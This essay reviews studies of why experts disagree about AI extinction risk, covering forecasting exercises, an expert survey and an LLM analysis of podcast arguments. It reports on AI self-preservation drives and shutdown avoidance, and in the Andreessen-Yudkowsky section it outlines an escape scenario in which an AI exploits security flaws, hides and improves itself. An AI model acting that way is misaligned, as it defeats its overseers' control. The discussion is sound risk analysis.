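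## A forecasting exercise between AI-risk sceptics and worried experts

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, paid two groups who disagreed about AI risk to take part in an adversarial collaboration. In this method, each side has to describe the other's views fairly, and then they try to agree on what evidence would bring them closer.

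The sceptics and the worried experts disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) defines this as human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with fewer than a million people alive or a world economy smaller than $1 trillion a year. A disaster that killed billions would not count if the survivors recovered.

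Each group had 11 members. The sceptics were nine superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting world events, and two domain experts. In an earlier tournament, all of them had put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity by 2100 below 1 per cent. The worried group was made up of AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew AI well. The Institute expected them to put the chance of catastrophe above 10 per cent.

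The sceptics and the worried experts debated on an online forum for eight weeks, and every two weeks each person had a video call with someone from the other group. Their main task was to find cruxes that events would settle by 2030. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried expert spent 31.

The two sides barely persuaded each other. The median sceptic's forecast rose from 0.1 to 0.12 per cent, and the median worried expert's fell from 25 to 20 per cent. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their forecasts said they did so because politicians and the public had started to take AI risk seriously after GPT-4 came out. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report a similar result from the earlier tournament, where four months of discussion didn't materially change either side's views.

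### Which outcome needs more luck

Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the disagreement. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked participants for the best arguments on both sides, the two groups' lists mostly matched. A reader of the Institute's summary noticed one gap. The worried group argued that many things would have to go right for humanity to survive, but the sceptics left this out when they summarised the worried group's case. The sceptics themselves argued that many things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out.

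The two groups disagree mainly about what happens by default, and some invented numbers show how much this matters. If extinction requires five things to go wrong, each with a 25 per cent chance, its probability is about 0.1 per cent. If survival requires five things to go right, each with a 95 per cent chance, its probability is 77 per cent, which leaves a 23 per cent chance of disaster. These results are close to the two groups' starting forecasts, although the second calculation is optimistic about every step.

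The sceptics started by assuming that the world usually changes slowly. The worried experts started from the history of species, in which the arrival of humans wiped out large mammals on most continents. The worried experts also put more trust in theoretical arguments with many steps. One commenter on the summary defended this, arguing that anyone who predicts a break with the past has to rely on theory. Another replied that long arguments about the future usually turn out wrong, whatever the reason for making them.

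### Agreement on powerful AI, and 405 years of disagreement

The two groups agreed almost exactly on one important forecast. The median sceptic saw a 90 per cent chance, and the median worried expert an 88 per cent chance, that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95 per cent of economically relevant mental work. People who disagree about whether AI is likely to cause human extinction can therefore expect much the same technology. If Bender is right that this expectation is inflated, careful forecasters who have no AI products to sell have made the same mistake.

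But when the Institute asked when AI would displace humans as the main force deciding what happens in the world, the median worried expert said 2045 and the median sceptic 2450. Three of the 11 sceptics said never.

The Institute also asked about a wider set of bad outcomes from AI, which included extinction, the loss of half the population and a steep fall in human well-being:

| When a bad outcome first happens | Sceptics | Worried experts |
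|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| Never in that time | 70% | 60% |

Each figure is a separate median, so the columns don't have to add up to 100. Over the whole thousand years, the sceptics saw a 30 per cent chance of a bad outcome and the worried experts 40 per cent. These similar figures don't show that the two groups disagreed only about timing, because the list mixes extinction with much milder disasters, and many participants on both sides stressed how unreliable forecasts over such long periods are. On the chance that AI would deliberately wipe out humanity by 2100, the sceptics' median was 0.02 per cent and the worried experts' was 12 per cent.

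Rosenberg and colleagues trace the disagreement to four questions: how soon AI will far surpass people at everything relevant, how often AI systems will develop goals that lead to extinction, whether killing everyone will remain difficult, and how well society will respond to the danger.

The sceptics gave several reasons why more than three centuries might pass between the arrival of powerful AI and AI taking charge. They expected a "long tail" of important tasks that still need people, as has happened with self-driving cars, and they thought robots would lag behind software. They also gave a 20 per cent chance that people would develop powerful AI but not use it widely, against 4 per cent for the worried group. Some thought AI would remain a tool even if people did use it widely, and others thought that human institutions or other AIs would keep it in check, as Jensen Huang and Yann LeCun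 do.

The long tail of tasks AI can't do supports the claim that people will keep some power better than the claim that change will be slow. If a project takes 100 hours and AI can do all but five of them, the project still needs people, but it could go almost 20 times faster.

### Why the next few years would settle so little

The participants and the Institute came up with about 250 possible cruxes. The Institute turned the most promising into 33 quick forecasting questions and four that participants studied for about an hour each. For each one, participants estimated how likely the event was and what they would think the risk of catastrophe was if it happened. These are some of the median answers:

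| Event by 2030 | Sceptics: chance | Sceptics: risk if it happens | Worried: chance | Worried: risk if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US economy grows at least 4% a year on average | 10% | 0.1% | 25% | 25% |
| AI alone writes five published review articles and five top-ten apps | 5% | 0.2% | 20% | 21% |
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, gain resources and avoid shutdown | 1% | 1% | 25% | 25% |
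| Major powers go to war with each other for a year | 2% | 0.2% | 11.5% | 40% |
| Experts agree on a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 0.1% | 5% | 2% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimate of the risk | 3% | 0.1% | 20% | 6% |

The questions about what AI can do were mostly poor cruxes, meaning that the answers would do little to settle the two groups' disagreement about risk. The sceptics gave AI a 20 per cent chance of solving new mathematical problems, and the worried experts gave it 10 per cent. Neither group thought success would change the risk much, so a result like an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis shouldn't bring their views together.

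Economic growth was a poor crux partly because participants interpreted it in opposite ways. The Institute asked what it would mean if the world economy grew by more than 15 per cent in a single year before 2070. Ten participants said this would make catastrophe more likely, eight said less likely and four said it would make no difference. Some thought such growth would show that dangerous AI was on its way, and others that people can control very powerful AI.

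A sceptic who puts the risk at 0.1 per cent also can't consistently expect to change her mind by much, because her forecast today should be the average of the forecasts she might hold later. If she thought she had a 20 per cent chance of ending up at 1 per cent, her forecast today would already have to be at least 0.2 per cent. And 2030 is a long way from 2100, so the answer to even a good question about 2030 can settle only part of the question about the century.

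Each group would have learned most from whether people like themselves changed their minds. The sceptics would have taken notice if the median superforecaster came to see at least a 5 per cent chance of extinction. The worried experts cared more about the views of five alignment researchers, including Paul Christiano and Nate Soares, whose opinions made no difference to the median sceptic. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants would take a change of mind among people they trust as a sign of surprising new evidence, which they consider a more likely explanation than tribalism. Christiano's recent warning about a takeover is in the opposite direction from the change the question asked about.

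### The question about evaluators

The most useful question for bringing the groups closer together was whether METR, then called ARC Evals, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that the best AI models could devise ways to copy themselves, acquire resources, and avoid being switched off "in the wild".

Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate this with a typical pair, whom they call Blake and Yael. Blake, a sceptic, put the risk of catastrophe at 0.2 per cent and Yael put it at 22.9, a gap of 22.7 points. If evaluators found these abilities, Blake's estimate would hardly change and Yael's would rise to 30.5 per cent, widening the gap to about 30 points. If they didn't, Yael's would fall to 19.4 and the gap would narrow to about 19. Based on both their views, the chance that evaluators would find the abilities was about 22 per cent. On average, learning the answer would bring the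 two about one point closer, which the researchers put at about 5 per cent of the original gap.

So the main effect of answering the question would be to reassure the worried experts. The median sceptic would become ten times more worried if the answer were yes, but put the chance of that at only 1 per cent. Some of the worried experts thought a yes would show that dangerous AI was closer, while others would be relieved that evaluators had caught the problem in time.

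The question stays open until the end of 2030. The July 2026 break-in is relevant, but the question can resolve yes only if evaluators reach a conclusion about all three abilities. Even a yes might not settle the argument, because one sceptic had already objected that models might have these abilities "only barely" and that discovering them would probably lead people to improve their safeguards.

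In *Conditional Trees*, another Institute study, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues looked for better questions by interviewing 21 AI experts and three superforecasters. They came away with 75 questions whose answers would significantly change the interviewees' views on AI risk.

### Who took part, and who didn't

With 11 people in a group, one or two different recruits could have changed its median noticeably. The Institute also chose people because they disagreed, so the size of the gap doesn't show how divided experts are in general.

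The sceptics were mostly skilled forecasters, not boosters, and several said they were worried about AI themselves. "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk," one wrote. The organisers did not recruit them for wanting to speed AI up, as Marc Andreessen does, or for thinking the whole project a con, as Bender does. The exercise is therefore good evidence that people can expect powerful AI without expecting doom, but weak evidence about what boosters believe.

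The worried experts were recruited through Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and the wider effective altruism community. Open Philanthropy's staff recommended many of them. They were probably good at explaining the case for concern, but they may have agreed with each other more than a random sample of worried researchers would.

Forecasting skill may not help much here either. Most of the evidence for superforecasters' skill comes from questions about world events no more than two years ahead, and this question covered 77 years. In the earlier tournament, the superforecasters' median date for an AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad was 2035, and the experts' was 2030. Google DeepMind and OpenAI both announced gold-medal scores in July 2025, about ten years before the superforecasters' date and five years before the experts'.

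Very small probabilities are also hard to interpret. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger describes asking members of the public for the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Their median answer was 2 per cent. After seeing the odds of some rare events, the same people said one in 30 million. Some of them may have been choosing the lowest number on offer to mean "very unlikely". Karger's team hadn't tried this on superforecasters, but the result is a reason not to read much into the difference between 0.1 and 0.12 per cent.

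The forecasts also date from spring 2023. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey from May and June 2026, experts and superforecasters both thought AI would more likely than not cause a major harm event by 2050. This doesn't show that the original sceptics have changed their minds, because the people and the question were different, and a major harm event can fall far short of extinction.

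### Common ground between *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology*

Something similar happened at a workshop in July 2025, when members of Narayanan and Kapoor's team and the *AI 2027* team spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the next few years and, to their surprise, found none. They then wrote a joint statement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which the magazine *Asterisk* published that November.

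Much of the agreement depends on how the two teams defined "strong AGI", as AI that can do virtually everything people can do, just as well but faster and cheaper. Both accepted that AI is a normal technology until strong AGI arrives, and that its arrival within the next decade would not be normal at all. They thought it would probably not arrive before 2029, and said they wouldn't be surprised if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris by the end of that year. They also agreed that AI will be at least as big a deal as the internet.

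Both teams also agree that nobody has solved alignment, that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned, and that today's systems should not have autonomous control of anything critical. They want companies to be more open, partly because rapid progress in secret could be catastrophic. It is striking that Narayanan and Kapoor signed this, since critics often cite the two of them as proof that the worriers are exaggerating.

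Their differences begin with strong AGI. Daniel Kokotajlo and his two co-authors gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035 for it. Narayanan and Kapoor think that building it would require slow feedback from the real world, and expect people to outperform the best AIs at many jobs for at least another 50 years. They also think other safeguards can help manage AI whose goals are wrong, while Kokotajlo's team expects those safeguards to fail as AI becomes more superhuman. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a separate reply from Kokotajlo's side at the AI Futures Project, also rejects the idea that superintelligence is meaningless or impossible. Much like the Institute's two groups, the two teams agree about the present but disagree about how capable AI can become and how well it can be controlled.

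Some of the common ground has become less secure. Both teams expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. The Riemann proof came a year after their statement, but a mathematician chose the approach, so whether it contradicts their forecast depends on what "independently" means. If Kokotajlo now expects an intelligence explosion in 2027, he probably no longer agrees that strong AGI is unlikely before 2029.

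The statement contains something close to a crux. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. This is an important exception, because elsewhere they have said that a breakthrough in AI's abilities shouldn't make anyone doubt them. The crux will only help if the two sides agree on what counts as self-improvement, which Elon Musk and Anthropic, for example, define very differently. The teams say they are working together on measures that would show which of their two futures is coming.

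## A survey of AI experts and an analysis of recorded arguments

The forecasting exercise had only 22 participants, and most of its sceptics were skilled forecasters who don't build AI. Two other studies include more people who build AI. One surveys AI experts, and the other uses language models to break down the arguments guests made on a long-running podcast.

### Who answered the survey

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts to find out why some fear a catastrophe and others don't. The survey went by email to 1,090 people, and about 10 per cent replied. Most of the 1,090 had written papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. About 100 were doctoral students, and about 20 were LinkedIn contacts. Most of the safety researchers came from ERA:AI, a fellowship in Cambridge that also supported the survey. People who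 already cared about AI safety may have been more willing to reply, so the sample may overstate how worried experts are.

The survey defined AGI as AI that is "better at STEM research than the best human scientists". This is a much higher standard than Philip Ball's, which is the average person, so someone could doubt that today's methods will reach it and still expect those methods to achieve a lot.

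To choose the questions, Field used Claude to extract the main objections to AI safety from 42 interviews another researcher, Vael Gates, had held with AI experts. The nine most common became statements that respondents scored from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), with 3 as neutral.

| Statement | Share of all who agree | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
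| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Some AIs, now or later, may have a welfare we should care about | 57% | 4.29 | 3.29 | 3.21 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Catastrophic risks are generally overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
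| Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Of the groups surveyed, industry staff differed most from safety researchers on whether existing methods can produce AGI. This is evidence against the idea that the people who build AI share the doomers' beliefs about its power. Industry staff were also the most inclined to think that future AIs will be tools without goals. In these answers they look more like the superintelligence sceptics Matthew Yglesias describes than the boosters Emily Bender describes.

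But people who work in industry aren't necessarily boosters. They disagreed more than any other group with the statement that safety work wastes time, and on average they agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe.

The three professions in this sample differ least on whether advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation. They differ far more on whether we can always turn AI off and on whether people exaggerate the risks.

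The first statement in the table is hard to interpret because it combines a date with an attitude. Someone who thinks AGI is near and harmless would disagree with the statement, and so would Steven Byrnes, who thinks AGI could be 25 years away and is very worried about it.

### Seven safety researchers

Very few of the people behind these averages were safety researchers. Field reports that 66.3 per cent of respondents were academics, 16.3 per cent worked in industry, 9.3 per cent were safety researchers and 8.1 per cent did something else. Those percentages don't fit 111 people, because 66.3 per cent of 111 is 73.6. They do fit 86 people, made up of 57 academics, 14 people in industry, 8 safety researchers and 7 others. Only 87 people reached the last third of the survey, so the question about jobs may have come near the end.

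The safety column seems to cover only seven of those eight people. When seven people score a statement in whole numbers, their average is a multiple of one seventh, and all nine averages in the column fit this pattern. For example, 3.57 is 25/7 and 1.86 is 13/7, and whole-number scores from eight people couldn't produce either average.

An average of seven answers doesn't show how they were distributed. A total of 25 points could mean that six people agreed that existing methods can produce AGI and one strongly disagreed, or that four agreed and three were neutral. So the survey can't be used to test Byrnes's guess that more than 95 per cent of people in AI safety expect language models to develop into superintelligence. Most of the seven had probably also been on the same fellowship, where they may have read the same things.

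Their answers about the off switch are clearer. The seven people's scores add up to nine points, so none of them can have agreed, and at least five must have strongly disagreed.

### Tools and agents

Field also found that the answers formed two clusters. In the one Field calls the "controllable tool" perspective, people who agreed that future AIs will be tools without goals tended to agree that catastrophic risks are overstated and that we can always turn AI off. In the other, the "uncontrollable agent" perspective, people who expected AIs to develop drives for self-preservation tended to think that researchers should worry about catastrophe.

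These clusters resemble the tool view and the agent view, but Field's labels combine two separate questions, whether AI systems will pursue objectives and whether people will control them. Yann LeCun answers yes to both, so he doesn't fit either cluster.

Many respondents also don't fit neatly into the clusters. In the survey, 77 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43 per cent agreed that such risks are overstated. These figures add up to 120 per cent, so if the same people answered both questions, at least 20 per cent agreed with both. Someone can consistently think that people exaggerate a danger and still want engineers to work on it. Some of the links within the clusters may also be weak, because Field counted any statistically significant correlation of at least 0.25 as a link. At that level, one answer accounts for only about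 6 per cent of the variation in the other.

The best evidence about boosters comes from a question about when we should build AGI, with the options never, eventually but not soon, soon, or as fast as possible. People who chose soon gave an average score of 3.4 to the statement that we can always turn off AIs that behave badly, and those who chose never gave 1.8. So people who want AGI sooner tend to trust the off switch more, as Marc Andreessen and Jensen Huang do. But 3.4 is less than halfway from neutral to "agree", so even this group wasn't very confident. The correlation also doesn't show whether trusting the off switch makes people want AGI sooner or the reverse.

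Field suspects that much of the scepticism comes from not knowing the research on AI safety. Of the respondents, 63 per cent had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the name. Instrumental convergence is the idea that AIs with very different final goals will seek some of the same things along the way, such as not being switched off. Among respondents who said they knew the concept of "scalable oversight", which means ways of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, 15 per cent thought we could always turn AI off, compared with 41 per cent of the rest.

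The causation could also run the other way, because people who worry about AI have more reason to read about it. The sample included safety researchers, who know these terms from their work.

The survey also tested whether reading changes minds. Each respondent read one of four short texts, assigned at random. Three were warnings, by Russell, the technologist Bill Joy and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, and the fourth was a Wired article that mentioned neither AGI nor extinction. Respondents became slightly more concerned, but the change was too small to rule out chance. Five minutes of reading is a weak test of whether ignorance causes scepticism, but the result doesn't support Field's explanation. The forecasters who argued for eight weeks also hardly changed their minds.

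### How language models took the podcast arguments apart

Koçak and colleagues studied the reasons people give for their views when they have hours to explain themselves, reasons that a survey mostly leaves out. The September 2026 version of their study covers almost all of the first 493 episodes of Lex Fridman's podcast, which came out between April 2018 and March 2026.

Three language models did most of the work. DeepSeek and Claude each did every step separately, and GPT-4.1 compared their answers and made the final decision.

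1. The models summarised what each guest said about AI's risks and its effects on people.
2. They picked out each conclusion and the premises behind it, including premises that the guest left unsaid but the argument needed.
3. They sorted the premises into five types, which were facts, forecasts, claims about causes, definitions and value judgements.
4. They labelled each conclusion optimistic, pessimistic or neutral on its topic.
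5. They paired every optimistic conclusion about extinction with every pessimistic one, and asked whether the same person could hold both.
6. If not, they looked for the premises that clashed. They called a clash a root if it didn't depend on any other clash between the two speakers.

The labels in the fourth step describe conclusions, and one person can be labeled both optimistic and pessimistic. The AI researcher Sergey Levine told Fridman that the present risks come from unreliable systems and human misuse, rather than from AI being too capable. The models labeled this as optimistic about extinction and pessimistic about reliability.

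Koçak and colleagues paired each of 87 optimistic conclusions about extinction with each of 106 pessimistic ones, which made 9,222 pairs. They removed 40 pairs in which both conclusions came from the same person, leaving 9,182. These pairs are not independent, because they all come from the same 193 conclusions. The models classified 82 per cent of the pairs as conflicting.

| Type of premise | Share of all premises | Share of root disagreements |
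|---|---|---|
| Claims about causes | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Facts | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Value judgements | 16.6% | 11.1% |
| Definitions | 5.5% | 4.0% |

Facts were the most common type of premise but caused only about a fifth of the root disagreements. Forecasts caused more than twice as many disagreements as we would expect from how often speakers made them. This is evidence against the idea that boosters and doomers expect the same technology and differ only in how they feel about it.

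However, the low figure for facts doesn't show that the two sides agree about what AI can do today. If one guest talks about jet engines and another about computer bugs, their facts don't contradict each other, so the models record no clash.

The figure for values is also uncertain, because guests left more than 40 per cent of the value judgements unsaid and the models filled them in. A model would probably fill in the ordinary view that human extinction is terrible, so it might miss unusual views, such as those of the early accelerationists who felt no special loyalty to biological life.

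The models were fairly consistent. In 86 per cent of cases, all three agreed on whether a pair conflicted. DeepSeek and Claude both found the same clash as GPT-4.1 74 per cent of the time, but they tied it to exactly the same premises only 60 per cent of the time. Two doctoral students checked 200 of the extracted arguments and accepted 196 without reservation. They compared the arguments with the models' own summaries, so they would have missed mistakes in the summaries. They also didn't check which disagreements were roots.

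The study's larger limits are that all its evidence comes from one podcast, whose host chooses the guests and the questions, and that it covers only the reasons guests gave in public. Koçak and colleagues assume that guests were trying to be coherent, but not that they were sincere, so an executive who played down a danger to protect his company would count as an optimist.

### LeCun against Yampolskiy

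The main worked example compares LeCun with Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who, according to Field, puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 99 per cent. Yampolskiy thinks controlling a superintelligence permanently is like building a perpetual motion machine, because people would have to write the most complex software ever made without a single bug and keep it that way for a century or more. A system that can rewrite itself makes this even harder, because it could store parts of its code where nobody is looking.

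LeCun answers that AI progress will be gradual. He compares AI to jet engines, which engineers made safe through decades of improvements, without starting from a general theory of safety.

The models found seven clashes between the two men and called three of them roots:

- **A forecast:** will AI improve slowly enough for safeguards to keep up?
- **A claim about causes:** can good AIs stop rogue ones, so that people recover from failures?
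- **A fact:** does the long history of countermeasures to new technology apply to a disaster that allows no second chance?

The second and third questions are nearly the same, because Yampolskiy answers both by saying nobody gets a second chance after extinction. The models treated the other four clashes, including the one over bug-free software, as consequences of the forecast. This seems wrong, because Yampolskiy would still think nobody could write software without bugs even if AI improved slowly.

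Yampolskiy and LeCun disagree about whether the risk from a superintelligence would fall as engineers learn from its faults. Suppose, for illustration, that it has a 1 per cent chance of a fatal failure each year. The chance of at least one such failure in 100 years is then about 63 per cent, and it keeps rising after that, which is Yampolskiy's point. If engineers instead learn from smaller faults and cut the yearly risk by a tenth every year, the total for the century is about 10 per cent and hardly rises afterwards. LeCun's comparison with jet engines assumes something like this. The comparison works if the early faults are small enough to learn from, but Yampolskiy assumes that the fault that matters will be too large for that.

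LeCun and Yampolskiy both assume that superintelligence will come, a belief that critics call inflated. But they disagree about how it will arrive and whether people can recover from mistakes with it.

### Andreessen against Yudkowsky

In an appendix, Koçak and colleagues compare Andreessen with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Andreessen repeated to Fridman his complaint that nobody can test the arguments about extinction. He also thinks these arguments are contradictory, because they describe a machine clever enough to destroy the world but so limited that a bug or a badly worded rule makes it go wrong.

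Yudkowsky describes how an AI might escape. Companies train their systems on computers connected to the internet. Once a system can find security flaws, it uses them instead of asking people for help, which is slow and might alert them. It then moves to computers that nobody watches closely, hides its escape, and improves itself until it can kill everyone.

The models found four disagreements between Andreessen and his opponent and classified two as root disagreements. One is whether the arguments about extinction can be tested at all, and the other is whether the escape scenario makes sense. Unlike LeCun and Yampolskiy, Andreessen and his opponent disagree mostly about what counts as a serious argument. Andreessen doesn't offer a rival forecast, so the comparison doesn't show how powerful he expects AI to become.

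The early steps of Yudkowsky's story can be tested, and something like them happened in the July break-in at Hugging Face. The last steps, in which an AI improves itself and kills everyone, remain untested, so Andreessen's complaint still applies to them. His charge of contradiction is weaker, because a machine can be extremely good at reaching a goal that its makers described badly, as in the paperclip maximizer example.

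### The commonest arguments on each side

Koçak and colleagues also had the models group the arguments about extinction by the causes they describe. These are the five that the most speakers used on each side:

| Optimists | Speakers | Pessimists | Speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| There is no credible near-term path to superintelligence | 10 | A misaligned superintelligence will pursue goals that have no place for people | 12 |
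| The danger is human misuse, because AI has no will of its own | 8 | Technology grows faster than human wisdom and oversight | 10 |
| People design AI, so it lacks the drives that evolution gave us | 5 | Self-improving AI will escape human control | 10 |
| Advanced AI will help to solve other threats to our survival | 5 | AI is improving faster than safety work | 9 |
| Other threats, such as nuclear war, matter more | 5 | A few people or states will use AI to control everyone else | 7 |

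The two sides' most common arguments don't contradict each other. Superintelligence could be far off and still be very dangerous when it comes. Someone who believes both would be optimistic about this decade but pessimistic about the century, and would disagree with the doomers only about timing.

The optimists' argument about drives directly addresses the pessimists' case. The pessimists reply, as Russell did to LeCun, that even a machine with no survival instinct would have a reason to stay switched on, because it has to be on to reach almost any goal. The optimists' claim is true of feelings, but the danger the pessimists describe comes from planning.

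The pessimists' claim that oversight is falling behind doesn't depend on superintelligence. The optimists' best answer is LeCun's argument about gradual progress, but the models identified only two speakers who relied mainly on the idea that developers will add safeguards as they go.

Some optimists also accept the last argument in the pessimists' column. LeCun said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that the concentration of power through proprietary AI was "a much bigger danger than everything else". He shares this fear with some doomers but calls their other fears overstated.

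The optimists fall into two groups of about the same size, although some speakers may be counted more than once. In the first group, ten speakers said that superintelligence isn't close, as Yglesias would expect. The second group's arguments all depend on AI becoming very powerful. Five speakers said that advanced AI will help to save us from other disasters, which is close to what Bender says boosters believe. Four argued that a truly intelligent machine would be too wise to pursue one destructive goal, and three that advanced AIs would be curious about us or lose interest in us.

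These counts combine interviews from eight years in which AI changed greatly. The models paired conclusions regardless of date, so they could match a remark from 2018 with one from 2026. Koçak and colleagues found that pessimistic conclusions became somewhat more common in later episodes. A guest who saw no path to superintelligence before ChatGPT may well see one now.
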